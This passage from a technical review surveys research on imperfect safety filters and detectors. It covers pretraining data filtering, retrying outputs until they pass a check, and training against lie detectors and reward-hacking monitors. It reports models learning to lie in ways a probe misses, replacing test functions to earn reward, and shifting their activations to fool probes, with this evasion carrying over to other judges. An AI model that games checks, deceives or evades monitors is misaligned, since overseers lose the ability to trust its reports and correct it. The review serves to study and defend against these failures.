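| O'Brien and colleagues, answers shown together | 18.0 points | 10.4 points | 42% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, answers scored separately | 11.3 points | −0.6 points | All of it |
| Chen and colleagues | 8.7 points | 5.8 points | 33% |

The margin is a better measure than raw accuracy, which fell by only 9% in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but it is less certain. They give each accuracy as plus or minus 0.4 points. If that is a standard error, the margin could have fallen by anywhere from about 22% to 44%. Choosing a threshold after seeing the results of several also tends to make it look better than it is. The table can't show which of the two filters is better, because the models, subjects and questions all differ.

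### Removing tokens instead of documents

A history of a hospital might contain two paragraphs about treating an infection. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep those paragraphs or discard the entire history. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a filter that removes only the unwanted tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for something dangerous, while preserving knowledge of biology.

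To label individual tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the corpus. One version of the filter keeps medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other replaces each medical token with a placeholder.

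The experiments used thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced biology ability less than removing documents did, even though the document classifier had the higher F1 score (0.94 compared with 0.89). A document classifier can label every document correctly and still discard good paragraphs or keep bad ones.

The advantage grew with model size. With medical tokens replaced, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30. The 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation. If the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, the largest model used only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest, so the study had no unfiltered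 model small enough for a direct comparison. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.

Rathi and Radford also tested how classifier errors affect filtering. The classifier already disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens, and they added errors by reversing some of its classifications at random. Reversing 10% of them, for example, raises the error rate to about 19%. Even a small increase made the filter much less effective, though further errors did progressively less damage.

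Their remedy is to lower the threshold until the filter catches nearly all the medical text, and accept losing a lot of good text. A large enough model can then learn what it needs from the good text that remains. In models of up to 521 million parameters, more aggressive filtering improved the tradeoff between losing medical ability and keeping other abilities as the models grew, but it also made every model somewhat worse at everything else.

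The paper concludes that even a bad classifier can make a good filter, but this test used the paper's best classifier. Lowering the threshold would filter out little of the medical text that a worse classifier doesn't recognize at all.

Token-level classifiers worked well even with crude training labels. Giving every token the label of its sentence or document made the resulting filter only slightly worse. In another test, larger classifiers were trained on labels from smaller ones, including their errors. The larger token classifier became more accurate than the smaller one, while the larger document classifier became less accurate than its smaller counterpart.

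A filtered model might also be harder to control, because it may not recognise the subject it should refuse to discuss. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused other questions. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

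### Filtering text about AI

Developers can also filter out text that might influence how a model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked in *Alignment Pretraining* whether models behave worse because they are trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly. Their blocklist removed general discussion of AI as well as negative portrayals of intelligent machines and other non-human characters. They suspected only the negative portrayals of causing the problem, so removing general discussion too favored recall over precision. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and the researchers replaced it by repeating some of the accepted text.

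Tice and colleagues tested models of 6.9 billion parameters on scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving the developers to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant. The synthetic documents described AIs in situations like those in the first set of questions, but the researchers wrote none for the second set.

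| Training data | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with about 1% synthetic documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with about 1% synthetic documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. A developer may therefore not need a very sensitive filter for this purpose. However, a model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 45% isn't clear evidence of a harmful tendency. The scenarios are also much simpler than those a deployed model would face.

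Other researchers had found that removing toxic text could make models easier to manipulate into harmful responses. To explain why filtering works in some cases and not in others, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not a general tendency such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which a model can pick up anywhere. Tice and colleagues' result complicates this explanation because their filter did change a tendency, though far less than adding new text did.

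### Training against the rejected documents

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of the rejected documents to make the unwanted knowledge harder to learn. Like Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi chose medicine as the target. A classifier ranks documents by medical content, and the filter rejects the highest-ranked ones until it has removed 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, the method takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting text from the most medical 5% of the corpus.

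The score has two cut-offs because a false positive does different harm at each. A good document wrongly included in the 20% is only lost, but one wrongly included in the 5% trains the model against something it should know. A missed medical document does harm in two ways, because the model learns from it and the suppression steps never use it.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers an attacker had to fine-tune each model on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

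| Model size (millions of parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 20 and barely changed how well the model predicted general text. Performance on biology fell more, as it did under filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is only a few hundred scientific papers, and 0.10 million is fewer than 20. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these amounts are small and every model they tested eventually caught up with the unfiltered one. They also pretrained each model only once and used the same classifier to build part of the test data, so some of their tests may miss the same material the classifier misses.

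These numbers are hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models withstood about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. The difference is probably due in part to how each study defined recovery. A model can learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers from little text, which makes it better at predicting them, but it needs the facts themselves to answer specialist questions. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also much larger, and their filtering had a narrower target. A claim that filtering resists a certain amount of fine-tuning is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used to decide when the knowledge had returned.

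### How much the missed documents matter

A developer choosing a threshold wants to know how another thousand misses would affect the model. These experiments give only indirect evidence, because changing a filter changes its misses and false alarms at the same time.

Some of the evidence suggests that a moderate number of misses does little harm. In *Deep Ignorance*, adding the classifier to both stages of training let some flagged documents back in, yet the average score on the target knowledge rose only from 29.9% to 30.5%. The fine-tuning results point the same way. If the blocklist missed 80,000 documents of average length, they would contain about 100 million tokens. The filtered models withstood fine-tuning on three times as much text, all of it on the target subject. (The comparison is loose, because a model may learn differently from documents scattered through pretraining.)

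Rathi and Radford's reversed verdicts did much more damage, probably because the errors were random and so let through central medical text as readily as borderline cases. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* had such a low threshold that it restored only the documents that looked least like the target. A filter's miss rate doesn't show which kind of document got through, so a developer who samples the accepted documents should record what a model could learn from the bad ones as well as how many there are.

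Models can also learn from small fragments of a document. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, trained on English documents that occasionally quoted a sentence or two of French, and people could still get it to produce some basic French. A document filter would have correctly labeled those documents English, but the model learned from the quotations anyway.

The timing of misses might matter too. Tice and colleagues found that synthetic documents changed a model's behaviour more when they were added near the end of pretraining, even with about a tenth as many documents. That would be a reason to set a stricter threshold for the final stage. *Deep Ignorance* doesn't support this for knowledge. Models with the stricter filter early and the looser one late did slightly better than models with the reverse, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

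In all of these cases, the effect appears to grow gradually with the amount of unwanted text. Poisoned documents, which someone plants in a corpus to corrupt a model, seem to work differently. Souly and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the number needed was nearly constant across model sizes, even though larger models train on far more text.

If that is right, residual contamination is the wrong measure of the danger from poisoning. Suppose 300 poisoned documents are enough to corrupt a model of any size. A filter with 99% sensitivity would let through 300 out of 30,000. If a larger model's corpus had ten times as many documents of every kind, the same filter would let through 3,000 at the same contamination rate. Reducing that to 300 would require a sensitivity of 99.9%. An attacker can also write documents that the filter is likely to miss, so its measured sensitivity may not apply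 to them.

The two findings are compatible because poisoned documents all push the model towards the same result, while documents that a biology filter misses mostly teach different things. A model needs a lot of text to become generally competent in a field. But if the danger came from one specific fact, a few missed documents might be enough to teach it, and the average score on a thousand-question benchmark would hardly change. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of text is also enough to change how well a model behaves.

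Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models got larger, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous ability from the few documents the filter misses. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion.

Until someone runs those tests, there is a good case for prioritizing recall when a filter targets a narrow, severe risk. In *Deep Ignorance*, rejecting everything the blocklist flagged removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and lowered general benchmark scores by about half a point. A developer with plenty of web text can accept that loss. It would matter more to someone training a model to help biologists, because the removed documents are concentrated in biology.

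### Supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt

Even a perfect filter only controls what a model learns in training. A user can paste a technical paper into the prompt, or the model can find one with a search tool. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on the target subject. Filtered models did well when they could read the abstract, but those that had also undergone circuit breaking did badly even then. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

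O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, the user could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This argument works for a single fact but is less convincing for a long technical task, where a model might help by explaining papers, combining them and spotting mistakes.

Their test doesn't establish how much a filtered model could help in that way. They designed the questions so that a non-expert given the abstract could easily answer them, so a high score shows only that the model can read. To apply what it reads, the model may need background knowledge that the filter removed. Rathi and Radford's filtered models repeated medical terms from a question but almost always used them wrongly, although those models were too small to show what a more capable one would do.

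O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model's ability to use information in its context can be an advantage when the model stays on the developer's servers. A developer could filter the knowledge out of the model, then give trusted researchers access to a database that contains it. Rathi and Radford add that a capable model would have to reason at length about unfamiliar material, giving a monitor more text in which to notice what the user is doing. Neither safeguard is available once people can download the model and run it themselves.

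## Retrying until an output passes a check

A developer who rejects an output can ask the model for another. In the simplest version, the model generates answers to a problem until one passes a check, such as a test suite or a language-model judge, and the developer accepts that answer. Retrying can produce accepted answers to problems that screening would otherwise leave unanswered, and it lets a cheap model eventually solve problems that it usually gets wrong. But the check passes some wrong answers, which limits how accurate the accepted answers can be, however many attempts the developer makes.

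### The limit for one problem

Let a be the chance that a single attempt is correct, s the chance that a correct answer passes the check and m the chance that a wrong one does. (In the screening-error model, s is specificity and m is 1 − Se.) An attempt is correct and passes with probability as, and is wrong and passes with probability (1 − a)m. Otherwise it fails, and the developer discards it and starts again from the same position. The accepted answer is therefore correct with probability

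as / [as + (1 − a)m]

The number of attempts doesn't affect the probability that an accepted answer is correct. If 30% of attempts are correct, and the check passes every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, that probability is 0.30/0.37, or 81%. Further attempts only make it more likely that some answer passes.

| Attempts allowed | Accepts a correct answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Accepts nothing |
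|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7% | 63% |
| 5 | 73% | 17% | 10% |
| 10 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| No limit | 81% | 19% | 0% |

A stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt beats the weaker model at any number of retries. m would have to fall to about 0.4% for 99% of the weaker model's accepted answers to be correct.

### Easy and hard problems

Accuracy across a set of problems falls as the developer allows more attempts, because the problems still unanswered after a few failures are mostly hard ones. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on easy problems and 10% of the time on hard ones, with the same check as before. Its accepted answers are right 99% of the time on easy problems but 53% of the time on hard ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 problems of each kind. In the last two columns, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −2 or −4.

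| Attempts allowed | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Share correct | Net value if a wrong answer costs 2 | Net value if it costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 91% | 800 | 600 |
| 2 | 1,162 | 174 | 87% | 814 | 466 |
| 5 | 1,332 | 320 | 81% | 692 | 52 |
| 10 | 1,451 | 427 | 77% | 597 | −257 |
| No limit | 1,515 | 485 | 76% | 545 | −425 |

Of the 900 problems that fail the first attempt, 810 are hard. After the second attempt, nearly all the easy problems have an answer, and each further attempt adds about nine wrong answers for every ten correct ones. Two attempts are best if the penalty for a wrong answer is 2, and one is best if the penalty is 4. If the penalty is more than 10, the developer should not use the model.

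In an extreme case, retrying can undo the screening completely. At the looser setting of the running example, the developer accepts 9,125 outputs, 100 of them bad, and rejects 875. The developer then regenerates those 875 until they pass. If every prompt has the same 5% chance of producing a bad output, about 10 of the replacements are bad and residual contamination stays at 1.1%. But if 500 of the prompts always produce a bad output and the others never do, a bad output is eventually accepted for each of those 500. Contamination is then 5%, the same as with no detector.

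Real problems vary a lot in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B solves problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### Evidence from programming problems

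Stroebl and colleagues appear to have been the first to describe this limit in full. They used short programming problems from two collections, HumanEval and MBPP, and accepted any program that passed a problem's original tests. They then ran the accepted programs on the much longer test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to find out which were correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

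Each model generated at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The less accurate a model was on a single attempt, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. Some weaker models' accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of retries could make those models as accurate as GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests. On nearly half of the HumanEval problems and 40% of the MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.

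Stroebl and colleagues argue that if the longer suites are imperfect, the true gap between weak and strong models is even larger. This conclusion holds if the longer suites miss bugs, but not if they reject correct programs, as a longer MBPP suite did in the inspection described earlier. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP problems on which the longer suite rejected every program that had passed the original tests, but less obvious false rejections may remain. This makes the size of the gap on MBPP less certain than its direction.

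Stroebl and colleagues then looked for the best number of attempts on HumanEval under several penalties for a wrong program. A correct program scored 1, and a problem with no accepted program scored 0. Even though extra attempts carried no penalty, the best number was often below ten. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong program, it was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. When the penalty was small, Code Llama and Cohere's Command models could often use many more attempts, because their share of wrong programs rose only slowly as they retried. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why these models differed from the others.

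A simplified version of their data resembles the example with easy and hard problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, they class 58% of HumanEval problems as easy and 42% as hard. The model's attempts are correct 87% of the time on easy problems and 13% of the time on hard ones. Every correct program passes the tests, and so do a quarter of the wrong ones. With these figures, the best number of attempts is three if the penalty for a wrong program is 0.7, two if it is 1 and one if it is 2.

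### Stronger models' mistakes pass more often

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may pass the check. Iyengar measured this share, m, for 17 models on HumanEval and found that it rose steadily with the model's accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. One likely reason is that a weak model's wrong programs often fail on any input, while a strong model's fail only on unusual inputs.

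Iyengar and Stroebl and colleagues measured different things, although Iyengar presents this as a replication. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is higher for weak models, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which is higher for strong ones. Both can be true. If Vicuna-7B were right 15% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, about 8% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with about 3% of GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o's mistakes are 20 times as likely to pass.

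A developer who switches to a stronger model therefore can't keep using the old m in the formula. For checks that give a score, changing the threshold may be enough, but a test suite has no threshold to change. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B and 8B on 19 reward models, which score answers for quality. With the same threshold for both Llama models, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers, which is what chance would produce.

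No generator in these comparisons is stronger than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Today's best models solve far more of these problems, so the measured rates don't apply to them, though the formula still holds.

### Asking more judges

When the check is a language-model judge, a developer can ask several judges and take the majority verdict. This raises the accuracy limit if it raises the ratio of s to m in the odds form of the screening-error model. It lowers the limit if it increases m by a larger factor than it increases s.

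Iyengar compared one randomly chosen verdict with the majority of nine, using eight judges (the same judge could vote more than once) and answers from Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the majority accepted 95.5% of correct answers, up from 93.1%, and 53.4% of wrong ones, up from 50.7%. The acceptance rate rose proportionally more for wrong answers. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more votes mostly confirmed the mistake. The share of problems solved barely changed.

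On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. The share of questions solved rose by 1.2 percentage points with four attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64. The same eight judges helped in one subject but not the other, so a developer would have to label some answers to find out whether the judges help in a given subject.

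### Dividing a budget between attempts and checks

Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a small labelled pilot to choose how to spend the budget. It estimates how difficulty varies, how often the check errs and how much the errors of different models or judges overlap, then predicts the success rate of each option. On problems outside the pilot, its choices came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best option in hindsight. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. For example, always asking for nine verdicts lost 3.8 points on GPQA, and always asking for one lost 2.6.

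SPLIT's advantage over a sensible fixed rule can be small. On competitive programming problems with real tests, it beat "use the strongest model" by only 0.3 points, which could be chance. Its largest gains, about 12 points on MATH, were measured with a simulated check and came partly from budgets too small for even one attempt by the strongest model.

How strict the check should be also depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar studied a coding agent with 32 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, with a language model judging its code. With one attempt per problem, a threshold of 0.5 cut the share solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct solutions and the agent could not try again. SPLIT used no check for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. But Iyengar counts a missing answer as no better than a wrong one. If wrong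 code does harm, the strict check could be worth using even with one attempt.

The same assumption affects how to share attempts among problems. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) compare retrying each problem until an answer passes with cycling through the unsolved problems, one attempt each. Cycling solves more problems on the same budget, because the first method can get stuck on a hard one. They prove that this also holds for imperfect checks, as long as the miss and false-alarm rates add up to less than 1.

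In a simulation with Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the check's miss rate was set at 25% and its false-alarm rate at 5%. In the first round, the check accepted 221 correct answers and, given those rates, about 67 wrong ones. By the end, nearly every question had an accepted answer, and 316 of these answers were correct, so about 184 were wrong. The later rounds therefore added 95 correct answers and about 117 wrong ones.

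Meir and colleagues count only correct answers, so every round helped by their measure. The same measure makes it look useful for a check to miss wrong answers when a developer retries each question until an answer passes, then moves to the next. With a budget of 500 attempts, this method solved 10.4% of the questions with a perfect check and 29.5% with the imperfect one, because wrong answers that passed let the developer move on from hard questions.

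### When retrying helps

Retrying works best with an exact check. If m is zero, every accepted answer is correct by the check's standard, and false alarms only add attempts. The table compares this with other changes to the original one-problem example.

| Change | a | s | m | Accepted answers correct | Average attempts until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 81% | 2.7 |
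| Exact check that rejects half of correct answers | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 6.7 |
| Same false alarms, but with misses | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 68% | 4.5 |
| Stricter threshold | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 94% | 3.9 |
| Better model | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 94% | 1.6 |

False alarms don't reduce accuracy if the check never misses a wrong answer. If it does miss some, each false alarm leads to a retry that gives a wrong answer another chance to pass before a correct one does. The stricter threshold is still worthwhile because it cuts m by a factor of five and s by only a fifth.

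A check that is good enough at the start of a search may not be good enough later. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) shows this mathematically for systems that search for new results, such as proofs or molecules. Suppose half of all candidates are wrong and 1% of those pass the check. While 10% of candidates are new and correct, the system accepts one wrong result for every 20 new correct ones. Once it has found the easy results and only 0.1% of candidates are new and correct, it accepts five wrong results for each new correct one. To keep the original ratio, the share of wrong candidates that pass would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.01%.

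A developer who can't improve the check can stop early. Iyengar proves that with N attempts per problem, misses reduce the share of problems solved by at most N times the average miss rate, m. If m averages 1%, four attempts lose at most 4 percentage points compared with a check that has no misses. In Iyengar's programming experiment, stopping at the first accepted answer to each problem saved 5% to 25% of the budget. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised the share solved by about half a percentage point. Accepted answers are most likely to be wrong on those problems, but the extra attempts helped in this experiment because the tests rarely passed wrong programs.

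Stopping after two attempts leaves 664 of the 2,000 problems in the example unanswered, and 656 of those are hard. The developer can abstain on these or, as Meir and colleagues suggest, send them to a larger model. If the larger model were right 60% of the time on the hard problems and 10% of its wrong answers passed, 94% of its accepted answers to the hard problems would be correct, compared with 53% for the original model. If 30% of its wrong answers passed, the figure would still be 83%.

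## Training on outputs that passed a detector

Unlike retrying, training on accepted outputs changes the model, and the new model may produce different kinds of bad output. Suppose a developer trains a model on the 9,125 outputs accepted at the looser setting of the running example, of which 100 are bad. If the new model produces bad outputs as often as they appeared in its training set, it will produce about 110 in 10,000. How many of those the detector flags depends on why it missed the original 100.

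| | Bad outputs in 10,000 | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| After, if the detector misses a random fifth | 110 | 88 | 22 |
| After, if it always misses the same kinds | 110 | 0 | 110 |

If the detector misses bad outputs at random, the new model produces the same kinds of bad output as before, and the detector still flags 80% of them. If the detector always misses the same kinds, those are the only bad outputs the new model is trained on, and the detector's sensitivity on the new model's outputs falls from 80% to zero.

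The problem gets worse if training also rewards the missed outputs more than good ones, as can happen when users prefer a pleasant lie to the truth. If each further round doubled the odds of a missed output, more than half of the model's outputs would be bad after seven rounds, and the detector would flag none of them.

### Dropping flagged outputs or penalising them

A developer can use a detector in two ways during training. Screening drops the flagged outputs, so the model learns nothing from them. Penalising keeps them but lowers their reward, so the model learns to avoid them. But the penalty depends only on what the detector flags, so a model can avoid it either by behaving well or by behaving badly in ways the detector misses.

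The difference between penalizing flagged answers and screening them out is easiest to see in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes each answer more or less likely depending on whether its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose two answers in a group are bad in the same way and the detector flags only one. With a penalty, the two get different rewards, which teaches the model to write more like the one the detector missed. Screening removes the flagged answer, so training no longer compares the two, but the missed answer still gets its full reward.

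### Training with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies what happens when a lie detector helps to label training data. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question and two responses. One response is truthful, and the other is deceptive, meaning that the background facts directly contradict it. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive response tells the company's finance chief that nothing unusual has happened.

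The detector is a probe trained on 5% of the examples. It flags lies in the rest, and simulated labellers then choose between the two responses in each pair. The labellers stand in for people who prefer a lie unless something alerts them to it, so an undetected lie is worth 2, a truthful response 1 and a detected lie −1. The chance of choosing response A over response B is

e^(value of A) / [e^(value of A) + e^(value of B)]

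An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time. (For a detected lie, the formula gives 12%, although the paper says 5%.)

If the detector caught lies at random with sensitivity Se, a lie would earn an average reward of 2(1 − Se) − Se, which is less than the 1 for telling the truth whenever Se is above one third. In the experiments, a detector with sensitivity well above one third was not enough to prevent lying.

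Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two algorithms, GRPO and DPO (direct preference optimization). For GRPO, they first trained a reward model to predict the labellers' preferences, then used it to score responses that Llama generated during training. DPO uses the fixed pairs of responses and no newly generated ones. The table gives results for three of the trained models.

| Algorithm | Detector's sensitivity during labelling | Trained model's responses that were lies |
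|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of lies jumped to over 85% once sensitivity fell below about 75%, and nearly all of those lies evaded the detector used in labelling. With DPO, the share rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic sensitivities. At 82% sensitivity, labellers preferred the lie about a fifth of the time, so the DPO model seems to have learned to lie about as often as labellers preferred lies, without learning which lies escape detection. A model can learn this with GRPO, which samples several responses to each question and compares their scores.

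Regularization also made a large difference. GRPO doesn't maximize the reward alone but

reward − β × (divergence from the original model)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. At a sensitivity of about 70%, the share of lies fell towards zero as β increased. With β below 0.05, about 90% of responses were undetected lies. At a sensitivity of about 90%, β mattered much less, and with DPO it made no significant difference. The original model had already been trained to be honest, so holding a model close to a dishonest one would presumably not help.

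Cundy and Gleave advise using detectors with a sensitivity above 90%, algorithms like DPO that involve little exploration, strong regularization towards an honest model, and a separate detector to check for evasion. In their experiment, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% raised sensitivity from about 68% to 91%. A developer who kept the lower rate to spare reviewers the few extra false alarms could end up with a model that lies most of the time.

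The 90% figure may not carry over to other systems. Even at that sensitivity, about 6,000 undetected lies would remain in the dataset, and an undetected lie still earns a higher reward than the truth. Cundy and Gleave think the model stayed honest because the reward model didn't learn this pattern from so few examples. When they used a better reward model, trained on the true values of the responses, GRPO training generally produced more lies at the same sensitivity. A larger reward model might also learn the pattern from fewer examples, in which case the developer would need a more sensitive detector. But lie detectors of this kind tend to be more accurate on larger models.

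### Random errors and systematic errors

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task as intended. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with GRPO in three settings and ran every experiment with ten random seeds. In a coding setting, the model could replace the function that tested its code. In a medical setting, it could earn half marks by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the third setting, it wrote short biographies and could gain more reward by adding details than it lost for making them up.

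Most experiments used the coding setting and two detectors, a probe and a language-model judge. Before training, the probe classified 76% of sample answers correctly and the judge 86%. When Wong and colleagues penalised answers that either detector flagged, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

They compared these detectors with simulated ones that flip the true labels of randomly chosen answers. Simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved the model's ability to solve problems at least as well as real detectors of the same or higher accuracy. A model can't learn to exploit random errors because no kind of hack reliably escapes detection.

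A passing answer earned a reward of 3.5 (3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles), and a flag subtracted 3. Against a simulated detector with 90% accuracy, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns more, at 1.55 before false alarms and 1.25 after them. With 70% accuracy, a hack earns 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65. Honest attempts earn more than hacks only when accuracy is above about 82%. The 70% detector therefore left an incentive to hack, so it is a poor result for the real detectors to do no better.

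*Verifier Errors in RLVR* and the other theoretical work discussed earlier describe a detector by its error rates. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examines checkers that consistently give the wrong reward to answers with a particular property. Depending on the property, such errors can delay training, stop improvement early or make performance collapse, so two checkers with the same error rates can have quite different effects.

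In the coding setting, the judges Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 each had a sensitivity of 67% before training and a false-alarm rate of about 4%. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy as training went on, though four judges are too few to establish a rule.

A model that learned to evade one judge also became better at evading others. In three runs with Qwen3 235B as the training judge, its accuracy on the model's answers fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by between 30% and 34%. This weakens the advice to hold back a separate detector, at least if that detector is another language model with a similar prompt.

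### How screening and penalties compared

Training can evade a probe in two ways. The model can write text that the probe already misjudges, or it can change its internal activations so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. Wong and colleagues call the second effect *representation drift*. They measure it by running the probe on the same answers twice, once with the trained model's activations and once with the original model's. In the runs with a penalty, models began hacking through text that the probe misjudged, and drift followed later. (Cundy and Gleave's detector always read the original model's activations, so only changes in the text could fool it.)

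Screening stopped representation drift completely, because the probe never penalized the model and so training did not push the model to lower the probe's score. But some models still learned to hack by writing text that the probe misjudged. Screening with language-model judges, which read only the text, did not help.

Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking better but also caused more drift, while small or rare ones didn't stop it at all. When Wong and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the probe's score and set its maximum at twice the reward for passing the tests, the models in 40% of runs stopped trying to solve problems and instead produced worthless answers that the probe scored as harmless.

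False alarms can cause drift even if the model never misbehaves. In one run with a low threshold, the probe initially flagged about 60% of answers. The model never began to hack, so every flag was a false alarm, and the model could avoid penalties only by lowering the probe's scores on ordinary answers. By the end of training, the probe's sensitivity on a set of known hacks had fallen from 89% to 48%. It also flagged almost none of the model's answers, which could be mistaken for success.

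Wong and colleagues nevertheless recommend a low threshold, because misses did more damage than false alarms. The table shows how the probe performed on coding answers at three thresholds, each chosen to give a specific false-alarm rate on other data.

| Intended false-alarm rate | Actual false-alarm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% |

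A developer who chose the conventional 5% would have missed about half of the hacks before training even started.

The medical and biography experiments combined a lower threshold and easier problems with a stronger judge or, when the detector was a probe, with screening. In the medical setting, both detectors reduced hacking to the level of models trained without the loophole. The probe's threshold was low enough to flag 48% of acceptable answers, but the models' medical accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. In the biography setting, the judge cut hacking by 86 points and the probe by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of invented biographies in earlier tests but caught only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

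The conference listing for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* says these improvements reduced hacking from 70–100% to 0%. The full paper claims only that some methods returned hacking to its level before training, a claim that fits the biography results better.

### Why screening with perfect labels still failed

Wong and colleagues also screened the coding answers with the true labels, which removed every hack from training. The model still learned to hack in four of ten runs.

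The explanation is that an answer counted as a hack only if it replaced the test function and its code was also wrong. If the model replaced the tests but solved the problem correctly, the answer stayed in the training data and earned the full reward. Training could therefore reinforce replacing the tests even when the data contained no hacks.

This invented example uses the paper's reward scheme to show how strong the effect can be. Suppose the model solves 20% of problems, and 100 of its 1,000 answers replace the tests. Of those 100, 20 are correct and 80 are hacks. The table compares screening to a penalty of 3 for each hack.

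| | Answers | Average reward with screening | Average reward with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the tests alone | 900 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
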